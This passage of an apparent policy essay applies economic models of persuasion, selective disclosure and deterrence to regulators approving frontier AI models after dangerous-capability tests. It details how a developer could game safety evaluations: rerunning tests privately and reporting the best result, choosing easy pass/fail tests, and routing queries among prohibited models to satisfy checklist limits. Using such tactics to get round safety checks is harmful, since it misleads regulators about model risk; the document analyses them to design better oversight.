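Above the minimum accuracy, a more accurate test can hurt the sender. Suppose 70% of models are dangerous and L is 1, so the minimum accuracy is 70%. A developer would win approval for 42% of models with a 70% accurate test, 34% with a 90% accurate one, and 30% with a perfect one, so it would have a reason to hide its best test. Gan and Li show that the receiver's best response is a quota with a minimum standard. The receiver promises the same overall chance of approval to every sender whose evidence is good enough, which removes the reward for hiding accuracy. A quota would be hard to apply to AI because a regulator might see only a few frontier models a year and would have to defend each decision separately.

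A regulator could instead commit to a stricter threshold than its own costs justify. If a regulator with L = 9 announced that it would approve only at a risk of 5.3% or less, the developer's best response would be to report the noisy test unaltered, and the regulator's loss would fall back to 0.44. But if it announced 5%, it would approve nothing and its loss would be 0.80 again. To set such a threshold safely, the regulator needs to know the test's error rates quite precisely, and nobody knows them that precisely for dangerous-capability tests. It would also have to keep its commitment and reject a model with an 8% risk, even though its own costs would justify approving it.

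### Whether developers can commit

All the approval rates above depend on the developer fixing its reporting rule in advance. If it could decide what to call a result after seeing it, and nobody could check, it would pass every model. A pass would then carry no information, so the regulator would keep its 20% estimate and refuse every model. The developer therefore does better if it can commit to a rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can never gain more from another form of communication than it gains with commitment, so 88.9% and 82.4% are upper limits for any developer with these tests.

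Their clearest real example of commitment is the drug trial. Researchers must register a trial publicly before enrolling anyone if they want a major medical journal to consider it, and companies must send their trial designs to the FDA in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. None of the 30 published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 57% reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 published later were registered, and 8% reported such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which researchers might have presented as the main one under the old rules. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so other changes, such as a shortage of good new drugs, could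 explain part of the fall.

Registration works only if someone compares the plan with the report. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major mismatch in 26.7% of 285 registered trials in gastroenterology and hepatology. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about a third across medicine. A mismatch can have a good scientific reason, but in one study that paper reviews, 19 of the 23 mismatches that could be assessed favoured a statistically significant result.

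*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that pre-registration is "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, and that the choice of scoring method can create or reverse an apparent safety result. Hong and colleagues, however, registered their biology trial's main outcome in advance, so they had to lead with a null result even though several later analyses looked more like uplift. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage AI agents do, froze its tasks, software and scoring before running any of the models reserved for the final test. If the researchers changed the test software after running one of those models, that model no longer counted and they had to start again with a new one.

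A plan for a dangerous-capability test would have to cover choices that do not arise in drug trials. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers state how many prompts they tried beforehand, on which models, and how they will count refusals. A rule for counting refusals would by itself have settled in advance whether GPT-6 Astra's result on OpenAI's laboratory know-how test was clean or a warning sign. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about whether the designers published a plan before they built the test, including how they would select tasks and how much access to the model they would have.

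Even a detailed plan does little to constrain a developer that has already run the test in private. A drug company cannot see a trial's results before giving anyone the drug, but a developer can test a finished model as often as it likes and then register the version of the test that gave the best result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses the same problem in research that uses language models to label data. It proposes registering the analysis first and then running it on the next suitable model to come out.

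To test this, they ran 11 set-ups on 20 models, looking for set-ups that produced a false finding, such as AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. In about 73% of cases, a set-up that produced the false finding on one model failed to do so on the next. Among models from a single company, the figure was still at least 50%. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a developer, whose next model is likely to resemble its last one. A developer would also have to file its plan before training was far along, since it can test unfinished versions of the model.

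Ordinary company reports fall far short of this standard. A regulator cannot tell whether the results influenced a developer's cut-offs, scoring of refusals or choice of runs unless the developer fixed these in advance in a dated plan.

Results that a regulator can verify may partly make up for the lack of a committed test plan. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, separate commitment into three parts: the receiver knows which tests the sender ran, the sender discloses every result, and the sender cannot falsify a result. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the sender can do as well with only the third part as with all three.

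In the paper's example, half of all products are good, and a buyer wants to be at least 75% sure a product is good before adopting it. A seller with full commitment would get the buyer to adopt two thirds of the time. If the seller instead runs a hidden number of tests, two on average, and shows only the best result, it can choose a test that passes every good product and a fifth of the bad ones on each run. The hidden attempts raise the share of bad products that eventually pass to a third. The buyer accounts for this and still adopts two thirds of the time. The seller makes up for the buyer's suspicion by using a more accurate test, which a developer with only the noisy test cannot do.

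## Unreported runs and selective disclosure

A developer that cannot falsify a result can still decide whether to show it. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that this freedom helps the developer very little. Suppose ten developers have tested their models, everybody knows they have, and a regulator can verify any result it sees. Based on the results, the models' chances of being dangerous are 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%.

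If all ten stayed silent, the regulator would assume each model had the average risk, 27.5%. The five developers with results below that would gain by showing them. The regulator would then assume an average risk of 40% for those still silent, so the developers at 30% and 35% would show their results as well. That would raise the average among the rest to 45%, and the process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until the only developer left was the one at 50%, which has nothing to gain by showing its result.

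The argument fails if the regulator cannot tell whether a developer has a result, because a developer with a bad result can then pass for one that never ran the test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, credit this point to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye.

Suppose developers in the running example show clean results and hide flags. When a developer reports no result, the regulator's conclusion should depend on how likely it thinks it is that the developer ran the test.

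| Chance that the developer tested | Risk if the developer is silent |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 100% | 66.7% |

A regulator with a 30% threshold would approve a silent developer's model if it thought the chance of a hidden test was below 53%. A regulator with a 10% threshold would refuse because it would consider even an untested model too risky. Hiding a test result that flagged the model therefore helps a developer mainly where it can release the model without showing any evidence, as it can wherever public bodies cannot block a release.

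Companies also often have innocent reasons for withholding information. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The White House had reportedly asked American companies that month to hold new models back from the institute, so the refusal may not have reflected a problem with the model.

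### Three private runs and one clean result

A regulator may also see a result without knowing how many times the developer ran the test. Suppose the developer in the running example runs the test three times in private and shows one clean result if it gets any. If the errors are independent, all three runs will flag a dangerous model 51.2% of the time (0.8³). The developer can therefore show a clean result for 48.8% of dangerous models, compared with 20% after a single run, and for 99.9% of safe models.

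The likelihood ratio is 0.488 ÷ 0.999, or 0.49, which only lowers the risk from 20% to 10.9%. A regulator that thinks it is seeing a single run will calculate 5.3% and approve the model under a 10% threshold, when it should refuse.

| Private runs | Dangerous models with at least one clean result | Risk after seeing one clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 36% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 10.9% |
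| 5 | 67.2% | 14.4% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 18.2% |

Rerunning a test helps the developer less when the misses are not due to chance. If half of the misses recur on every run, 36.8% of dangerous models can show at least one clean result in three runs, and the risk is 8.4%. But when the misses come from poor elicitation, the developer can try several sets of prompts and tools and report the one that gave the lowest score.

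The same three runs would be very useful if the developer reported them all. If the errors are independent, three clean results would put the risk at 0.3%, two clean results and one flag would put it at 9.0%, and one clean result and two flags would put it at 78%. A developer with any of these records can truthfully report one clean result.

If a dangerous release is nine times as bad as a needless refusal (L = 9), the regulator should approve models with at least two clean results in three runs. Its expected loss would be 0.21, compared with 0.44 for a single run. Developers would also gain slightly, since the regulator would approve 79.8% of models instead of 76%. If developers hide the extra runs and the regulator suspects nothing, its loss is 0.88, more than the 0.80 it would lose by refusing every model untested.

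Hidden runs also hurt honest developers, because a developer that ran the test once has no easy way to prove it. Suppose some developers run the test once and the rest run it three times and report only the best result. A regulator with a 10% threshold should keep accepting clean results until about 82% of developers are hiding runs. With a 7% threshold, it should stop accepting them at about 27%, and honest developers will lose their approvals along with the others.

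Officials may not make this correction. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which choosing which evidence to show often distorted communication more than concealing evidence did. Some recipients only partly allowed for the selection, though a minority of senders revealed more than the theory predicts.

### Why developers choose pass/fail tests

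A developer can also select among tests. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, a seller who does not know the quality of an asset privately picks a test. The test may yield nothing verifiable. If it yields a result, the seller decides whether to show it. Buyers learn which test the seller picked only if the seller shows a result. Either way, they pay the asset's expected value given what they know.

The seller ends up choosing the test after which silence would deserve the lowest price, because buyers cannot see which test a silent seller took. Suppose buyers expect test A, and silence after test B would deserve a lower price than silence after A. A seller who secretly switches to B can show B's good results at full value and hide the bad ones, and buyers will still pay the higher price for silence after A. Buyers should therefore expect the test with the lowest price for silence, since only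 that test gives the seller no reason to switch.

This pressure helps by pushing sellers towards tests that are more accurate and more likely to produce a result. But the price a seller gets when it reports no result depends only on the results it would hide, so the seller gains nothing from detail in the results it shows.

Suppose that an asset's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that half of all tests yield no result. If the test reveals the exact value, the seller shows any result above 41.4, and buyers pay a silent seller 41.4. Buyers pay a silent seller the same price if the test is pass/fail with a pass mark of 41.4. Every seller who passes gets 70.7, whether the asset is worth 42 or 99. If the pass/fail test is slightly cheaper or more likely to give a result, sellers will choose it.

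They will also set the pass mark too low. In this example, prices would track true values most closely if the pass mark were about 62. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator can make prices more informative by imposing a minimum standard, which also reduces the number of sellers who pay for tests.

Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, finds a similar result for a sender who, like a developer, wants a receiver's approval rather than a high price. If testing seldom produces evidence, the sender chooses a pass/fail test. A regulator therefore has a reason to set the pass mark itself, and another reason to ask for the underlying score.

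An easy test can also hide a real difference between models. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it used a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single right answer. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later ran a harder version, in which the model must identify every right answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe this case in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and suggest that the single-answer version may have been too easy to separate the two models. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so the case is not evidence that OpenAI chose the easier one to get a reassuring result.

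### When compulsory disclosure backfires

Requiring developers to disclose every test result may lead some of them not to run the tests.

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company that can keep testing a product until a deadline, after which a regulator decides whether to withdraw it. The two would agree on the decision if they knew whether the product was safe, but the company will tolerate more risk. Testing may reveal the answer at any time, and the longer it doesn't, the more dangerous the product looks.

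If the regulator can see the tests, a company whose product is already on sale may stop testing early, because further tests could produce enough evidence of danger for the regulator to withdraw the product but not enough for the company to want it withdrawn. If the tests are private, the company can continue testing without that risk. It will withdraw the product itself if it finds something bad enough, so the regulator can infer from its silence that the product at least meets the company's own standard.

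A simplified version with made-up numbers shows when each rule is better. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that a test has three possible results.

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong warning | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Weak warning | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Clean | 60 | 600 | 9% |

The regulator has L = 3, so it allows release if the risk is at most 25%, and it would allow an untested model. One developer has L = 1 and would release at a risk of up to 50%, and another has L = 2 and would release at up to 33%. Both developers would hold back a model after a strong warning and release it after a weak one, whereas the regulator would stop it in both cases. The next table counts each safe release as a benefit of 1 and each dangerous release as a harm of L.

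| What happens | Developer with L = 1 | Developer with L = 2 | Regulator with L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, all models released | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| Private test, models with strong warnings held back | 640 | 500 | 360 |
| Published test, only clean models released | 540 | 480 | 420 |

Under compulsory disclosure, the developer with L = 1 does better without a test (600 against 540), so it doesn't test, and the regulator gets 200 instead of the 360 it would have got by allowing secrecy. The developer with L = 2 tests under either rule, so compulsory disclosure raises the regulator's benefit from 360 to 420.

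This matches Herresthal's general result. If the regulator already leans towards keeping a product on the market, compulsory disclosure helps when the company's standards are close to the regulator's and harms both sides when those standards are far apart. If the regulator leans towards refusal, the company has no approval to lose and will keep testing, so compulsory disclosure does no harm.

In the running example, a regulator with a 10% threshold would refuse an untested model, so it can safely demand every result. The objection matters more where a developer can release an AI model without permission. Even there, the problem comes from making disclosure compulsory while leaving testing optional. A regulator that could require both would get the 420. But requirements to test don't always work. Herresthal notes that drug companies often fail to carry out the studies that regulators request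 after approving a drug, or to release all their findings.

### What AI companies report

A safety report can leave out the version of the model that a regulator most needs to know about. A clean result on the finished product may only mean that the model refused the requests, in which case anyone who gets around the safeguards can use the dangerous capability. Testing only the version without safeguards doesn't show how well the safeguards work.

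In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed company reports and found that few included safety evaluations from both before and after mitigation.

| Company | What it reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (o1) | Both versions, with scores |
| Anthropic (Claude 3 and 3.5) | A "low-refusal" version only, without saying how often it still refused |
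| Google (Gemini 1.5) | The version with safeguards only, with no refusal rates |
| Meta (Llama 3.1) | One sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, without saying which version it tested |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | No details for either version |

Google's omission mattered because its cloud service at the time let customers retrain Gemini 1.5 on any data, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Meta reported hacking tests "without guardrails", but the model still refused some requests, so those scores may have been too low. Outside evaluators mostly tested the versions with safeguards, possibly because companies gave them no other versions.

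Reed and colleagues used a reporting standard to check the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, which covered o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these companies because their reports were among the most detailed. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met. No report met the remaining seven. None gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a statement of what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

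Without that last item, readers cannot check whether the conclusion follows from the scores. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test. Beating experts on a written test does not make a model dangerous, as the biology trial with novices showed, but a company that considers such scores reassuring should explain why.

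The reports also often omit basic numbers. Kaur looked at nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and found only one harm rate with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None reported how closely the results of similar prompts resembled one another, so a reader could not work out how much independent evidence the documents contained. Kaur calls the review preliminary. It appeared in July 2026, but its newest document dates from May 2025.

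### Whether the 2026 reports are better

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives the average expert score and the cut-off for its virology test, and reports scores with refusals counted both ways. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been much easier to interpret with the same information.

The evidence on the industry as a whole is less encouraging. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a panel of experts graded nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the highest grade for risk assessment, a C+. The panel credited all three with documented tests of model versions that do not refuse requests, which suggests that the gap Bowen and colleagues found has narrowed among the leaders. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F, and reviewers found that xAI had published no data on its model's ability to do AI research.

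None of the nine companies had run an uplift trial on the flagship model that the index examined. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its grades are judgements. It relied mainly on public information and had to assume that companies' official reports were true. A developer that ran a test three times and published only the best result would therefore get the same grade as one that ran it once.

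Developers report even less about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Researchers examined 30 agents and found that developers had published a dedicated system card for only four, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

### Why companies hold results back

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some results private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers models that companies use for their own research. Details about these models can reveal a company's strategy to competitors or help an attacker evade its safeguards. Running the tests takes staff and computing power, and the results may attract unwelcome attention. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries, delay releasing sensitive facts, and share the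 details confidentially with regulators or trusted outsiders. They concede that this cannot fully protect a company's reputation, since a regulator may also dislike what it learns.

A detailed report on a biological safety evaluation could help someone cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore sorts information into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Companies can publish their methods and main findings, share full threat models within trusted networks, and keep specific vulnerabilities private.

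The Forum adds that the right tier for some items, including the main findings, may depend on the results. This is a sensible security precaution, but it may make worrying results less likely to reach the public than reassuring ones. A missing result is then a mildly bad sign, for the same reason that silence makes a developer look worse in the running example. The regulator largely avoids this problem if it receives everything, even what the public doesn't see.

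Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The trade secrets they want to protect can overlap with the information a reader needs to judge a model's risk. Governments also withhold results. Officials told the American testing centre to pause public reports of its model reviews while the administration put an executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

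### Registering tests and counting runs

Hidden runs are a problem because the regulator doesn't know how many there were. A registry would address this by having the developer record each test and its scoring rules before running it, and later account for every entry. An entry with no reported result would stand out, which would restore the condition for unravelling, that the regulator knows a result exists.

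The registry would need a definition of a run. Software crashes spoil some tests, and a developer should be able to discard those. But it should list them with the reason, since "the tools weren't working" is an easy excuse for discarding a run that flagged a problem. If the definition covered only the final version of a model, a developer could keep making small changes and retesting until it got a clean result, then call that version final. It would be safer to require results for every version that closely resembles the released one.

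Reports should also give exact counts. "One clean result" could mean one out of one, with a risk of 5.3%, or one out of three, with a risk of 78%. Kaur proposes a template that includes the number of trials, the number of harmful outcomes, what counts as a trial, how many answers the testers drew for each prompt, and how strongly results are correlated within a group of similar prompts. It also has entries for false alarms and for how often the same procedure catches a model known to have the capability. Kaur says developers already have all this data when they run a test. That is true of the counts but seems optimistic for false alarms.

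A registry doesn't include runs that the developer never enters. An outside evaluator can help by keeping control of the test. SecureBio runs its private tests for developers and gives them only summary scores, so they can't train a model to do well on particular tasks. An evaluator that holds the only copy of a test also knows how many times each developer has used it.

The regulator can also ask for one more run and watch it. In the running example, a developer that shows the best of three hidden runs leaves the risk at 10.9%. A clean result on the watched run would lower that to 2.6%, well below the 10% threshold. If half of the misses recur on every run, the clean result would lower the risk from 8.4% to 3.5%. The regulator would only need to allow for the possibility that the developer had picked its best result, without finding out what it had done in private.

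## Deterring developers of dangerous models from applying

A developer's private knowledge can also work in the regulator's favour. If applying for approval is expensive and dangerous models usually fail the test, a developer that knows its model is dangerous is better off not applying. Economists call it separation when the developers of safe models apply and the developers of dangerous ones don't. Separation is possible even if the test makes many errors, but only if nobody can release a model without approval.

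### When applying is a bad bet

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, worked out the condition for drug companies. A company that knows its drug is bad has to pay for a trial, and it gets the profit from approval only if the trial comes out wrong. It will stay away if

chance of passing ≤ cost of the test ÷ gain from approval

A good drug has a better chance of passing, so the same trial can still be worth paying for. The regulator must announce its rule in advance and stick to it, but it doesn't need a prior estimate of how many drugs are bad, because the rule works regardless.

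Tetenov puts this limit at about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial. The slides of Tetenov (2017), *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, base this on an average trial cost of $119.2 million and an approval worth about $802 million. The $802 million is the average research cost of an approved drug, which Tetenov uses in place of profit because earlier data showed that the two were roughly equal. The best-selling tenth of drugs have 5.5 times the average sales, which lowers their limit to 2.7%. A single trial that passes 5% of bad drugs would therefore deter the maker of a bad drug with average sales, but not the maker of one with blockbuster sales.

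Late-stage drug trials take two to three years, while METR can test an AI model in a week or two, so the cost of testing will probably deter few AI developers. Suppose, for illustration, that a test costs $10 million and approval is worth $2 billion. The miss rate would have to be 0.5% or less to deter a developer that was certain its model was dangerous. At the running example's miss rate of 20%, that developer would expect to make $390 million by applying.

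Moving the cut-off until the miss rate fell to 0.5% would deter that developer, but if the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of equal width, the test would then flag 67% of safe models. Requiring three clean results out of three would reject only 27% of safe models if the errors are independent. A dangerous model would pass all three runs 0.8% of the time, which is below the highest pass rate that still deters the developer, now 1.5% because testing costs more. The developer has to pay for all three runs in advance, because otherwise it could stop after the first flag and save most of the money. Three runs no longer deter the developer if half of the misses recur on every run. About 10% of dangerous models then pass all three, and applying is worth about $170 million to their developers.

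### Penalties for flagged applicants

A regulator can also make failure more expensive. To deter a developer that knows its model is dangerous, the penalty for a flag has to be at least

(miss rate × gain − cost of the test) ÷ (1 − miss rate)

With a 20% miss rate, that is $390 million ÷ 0.8, or about $488 million. A safe developer has a 10% chance of paying it, which costs $49 million on average. Its expected profit from applying is still $1.74 billion, so it applies.

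An application fee of $390 million, payable whatever the result, would deter the same developers. But every safe developer would pay it too, so the penalty for failing separates the two groups much more cheaply. Neither works unless dangerous models fail more often than safe ones. If the miss rate were 90%, both kinds of model would pass equally often, and any penalty that deterred one kind of developer would deter the other.

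A fee alone can sometimes separate good applicants from bad ones. Tetenov (2014) shows in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* that this is possible if companies know how good their products are and good products earn more than bad ones. But the same abilities can make an AI model both dangerous and useful, so dangerous models may earn as much as safe ones, and an AI regulator probably still needs the test.

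Separation, where only developers of safe models apply, would greatly help the regulator. If releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as refusing a safe one (L = 9), the expected loss is 0.44 with the noisy test alone. Separation would reduce it to 0.08, all from false alarms. At L = 19, where the test alone was worthless, separation would reduce the loss from 0.80 to 0.08.

A regulator that relies on deterrence can also be too strict. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model companies that decide whether to apply and how many patients to enrol in a trial. They identify a critical standard, at which a company whose product is only as good as existing ones would break even. No company with a worse product applies at that standard, so tightening it further prevents no bad approvals and loses good products. In the AI example, the equivalent is the highest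 miss rate that still deters a developer of a dangerous model:

(cost of the test + penalty) ÷ (gain + penalty)

| Penalty for a flag | Highest miss rate that deters | Safe models flagged at that miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 67% |
| $100 million | 5.2% | 31% |
| $488 million | 20% | 10% |
| $1 billion | 34% | 4.5% |

The last column again assumes bell curves. Larger penalties let the regulator loosen its cut-off and flag fewer safe models, but more dangerous models will then get through if deterrence fails.

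Hossain and colleagues applied their model to rough public figures for drug costs and revenues. The usual 5% standard was about right for drugs with median revenue. For cancer drugs that earn around $5 billion, the critical standard was between 10% and 20%, so the 5% standard may be keeping out effective drugs that don't earn enough. A fixed penalty would likewise keep out safe AI models with small markets. With a penalty of $488 million, a developer would not submit a safe model worth less than about $65 million, so the penalty should rise with the expected gain.

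Drug companies also pay to develop the drug, typically about $650 million for a cancer drug. Training costs could deter AI developers in the same way, but only before training starts. A developer that expected its next model to be dangerous would not spend $390 million training it for a 20% chance at $2 billion. Once it has spent the money, the training cost no longer affects its decision to apply.

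### Letting the reward grow with the evidence

A regulator can let a company earn more when its evidence is stronger, instead of choosing between full approval and refusal. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) begins with a $10 million trial that passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. A company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial if approval is worth $100 million, but gains $40 million if approval is worth $1 billion, so in the second case such companies apply. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

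Bates and colleagues propose that the regulator offer companies a contract that caps their profit for each possible trial result. Companies with bad products won't apply if the cap, averaged over the results a bad product would get, is no more than the cost of the trial. They prove that only contracts with this property protect a regulator that doesn't know how common bad products are.

One way to meet the condition is to cap the developer's profit at the cost of testing multiplied by the strength of the evidence. In the running example, a clean result is 4.5 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, and a flag is one eighth as likely. If the developer pays $10 million for a series of independent tests, the regulator can start the cap at $10 million, multiply it by 4.5 after each clean result and divide it by eight after each flag. One clean result would allow a profit of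 $45 million, two $203 million, three $911 million and four $4.1 billion. For a dangerous model, the cap averages exactly $10 million however many tests there are, so its developer can't expect to make more than it spent on the tests.

If half of the misses recur on every run, though, clean results are never more than about 7.3 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. The permitted profit then peaks at $73 million. No developer would build a frontier model for that, so such a contract gives developers a strong reason to pay for better tests. Regulators would also find it hard to cap profits directly. They might limit the number of paying users instead, which has the same drawbacks as any limited release.

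Evidence often arrives gradually, and a developer may want to stop testing while the results are in its favour. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contracts to this case. The regulator sets milestones for the strength of the evidence and grants part of the reward when the applicant first reaches each one. Whenever the applicant decides to stop, a bad product has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching evidence of 10 to 1 in its favour, at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 100 to 1, and so on. For an entry fee of $10 million, the regulator could allow $20 million at 10 to 1, another $300 million at 100 to 1 and another $1.68 billion at 1,000 to 1. A dangerous model would then earn at most $6.7 million on average, which is less than the fee. Hidden runs would undermine this contract too, because every run has to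 count towards the total.

Bates and colleagues also checked when American drug approval stops deterring companies with worthless drugs, assuming that the trials cost $50 million in total. Under the standard requirement of two successful trials, a placebo has a 0.0625% chance of approval. A company that submits one loses $44 million on average if approval is worth $10 billion, but gains $13 million if approval is worth $100 billion. Under the loosest procedure they considered, which accepts one success in two trials, the company would gain $444 million on average if approval is worth $10 billion.

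Bates and colleagues point out that the earlier analysis, which put the best false-approval rate for pancreatic cancer drugs at around 25%, did not account for how a looser standard would change which drugs companies submit. At that rate, a company would profit on average from submitting a placebo whenever approval was worth more than $200 million.

### When there are several requirements

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem on when a rule can achieve perfect separation, meaning that every developer that complies with the rule expects to profit from applying and no other developer does. The theorem uses each model's evidence distribution, which is how often the model produces each possible test result. Perfect separation is possible if and only if borderline cases count as non-compliant and every random mixture of non-compliant distributions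 is also non-compliant. Rules for AI models usually contain several requirements, such as separate limits for biology and hacking, and such rules can violate the mixture condition. The theorem sets no minimum accuracy for the test, although with a poor test the compliant developers' expected profit may be tiny.

Suppose a rule requires that fewer than 5% of a model's answers to biology questions be harmful, and fewer than 5% of its answers to hacking questions. Model A gives harmful answers to 8% of biology questions and no hacking questions. Model B does the reverse. Each breaks one limit, but a developer that owns both can send each question to A or B with equal probability. Users then get harmful answers to 4% of questions of each type, which satisfies the rule, although the developer has improved neither model.

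If the regulator accepts every record that satisfies the checklist, this developer is approved. In Singh and colleagues' framework, a licence assigns a payment to each possible test result, so the expected payment for a mixture is the average of the expected payments for its parts. If A and B both lose money, the mixture does too. But a single model that gives harmful answers to 4% of each type of question produces the same evidence as the mixture, so its developer would also lose money and does not apply.

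The conservative fix is to treat every mixture of non-compliant distributions as non-compliant. In this example, the two 5% limits become a single 5% limit on the sum of the two rates. A model with 2% harmful answers of each type still complies, but one with 3% of each no longer does. The fix rules out half of the combinations of rates that met the original checklist. With three such limits, it would rule out five sixths.

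The regulator could replace the checklist with a limit on an average, which never causes this problem. But a limit of 4% on the average of the two rates would admit a model that gave harmful answers to 7% of biology questions, as long as it did so for at most 1% of hacking questions. The regulator has to decide which of these problems it would rather accept.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the loophole in a simulation. A provider with three prohibited models chose among them at random for each query. A regulator that compared the results with each prohibited model separately granted a licence, while one that also ruled out mixtures did not. Companies already use software that routes queries to different models, so this would not be technically difficult. The theorem assumes that the regulator sees only the answers. A regulator with access to the underlying models could test each one separately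 and catch those that are prohibited.

### What developers know and can pay

The penalty of $488 million deters a developer that is certain its model is dangerous. One that is 99% certain would still expect to make $17 million by applying, because of the 1% chance that its model is safe. Developers are rarely that certain, and the less certain a developer is, the larger the penalty needed to deter it.

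| Developer's own estimate that its model is dangerous | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 100% | $488 million |
| 67% | $1.5 billion |
| 50% | $2.4 billion |
| 33% | $4.0 billion |

A regulator with L = 9 would want developers to stay away if they put the chance that their model is dangerous above 33%, because above that level it would refuse approval even after a clean result. To deter them, it would need a penalty of $4 billion, twice the gain from approval.

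A smaller penalty can still be useful. Suppose that each developer's private information comes from one run of a test as accurate as the regulator's, with independent errors. After a private flag, the developer puts the risk at 67%, and a penalty slightly above $1.5 billion deters it from applying. After a private clean result, it puts the risk at 5.3% and applies. If the regulator's own test also comes back clean, the risk is 1.2%, the same as if the regulator had seen both results. The penalty lowers the regulator's expected loss at L = 9 from 0.44 to 0.22. But if developers can rehearse the regulator's own test in private, a penalty won't deter those whose dangerous models always pass it.

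Uncertainty does more harm when developers have a small chance of enormous success. In Tetenov's 2014 analysis, the rule still protects the regulator from unsure applicants if the test errors follow a bell curve and each improvement in quality adds no more to the applicant's gain than the one before. Without the second condition, the rule can fail. In one example, testing costs 0.5, and a bad product earns nothing, a neutral one 1 and a good one 10. An applicant that is 90% sure its product is bad still expects a profit of 0.34, while the regulator expects a loss. AI developers hoping to build the dominant model may be in a similar position.

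The regulator can learn more about what developers believe by letting them choose from a menu of test standards, each with its own costs and rewards. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) show in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* that each applicant's choice can reveal how likely it thinks its product is to be bad, at almost no extra cost to the regulator.

For example, a regulator with L = 9 could offer developers a choice between the original cut-off with a $4 billion penalty and a stricter one with an $850 million penalty. The stricter cut-off misses 5% of dangerous models and flags about 32% of safe ones. Developers that estimate their own risk at below about 13% would choose the original cut-off, those between 13% and 60% would choose the stricter one, and those above 60% would not apply. The regulator would prefer the stricter cut-off above about 14%, so nearly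 every applicant would choose the cut-off that the regulator would have chosen for it.

All of this assumes that developers can pay the penalty. A start-up with $100 million would lose at most that much, whatever the official penalty. If the test had a 20% miss rate, the start-up would expect to make $310 million by submitting a model it knew was dangerous. The regulator could demand the full penalty as a deposit before the test, but that would also shut out start-ups with safe models that couldn't raise the money. Risk aversion may also keep out some companies with good products, though Bates and colleagues show that risk-averse companies with bad products will still stay away.

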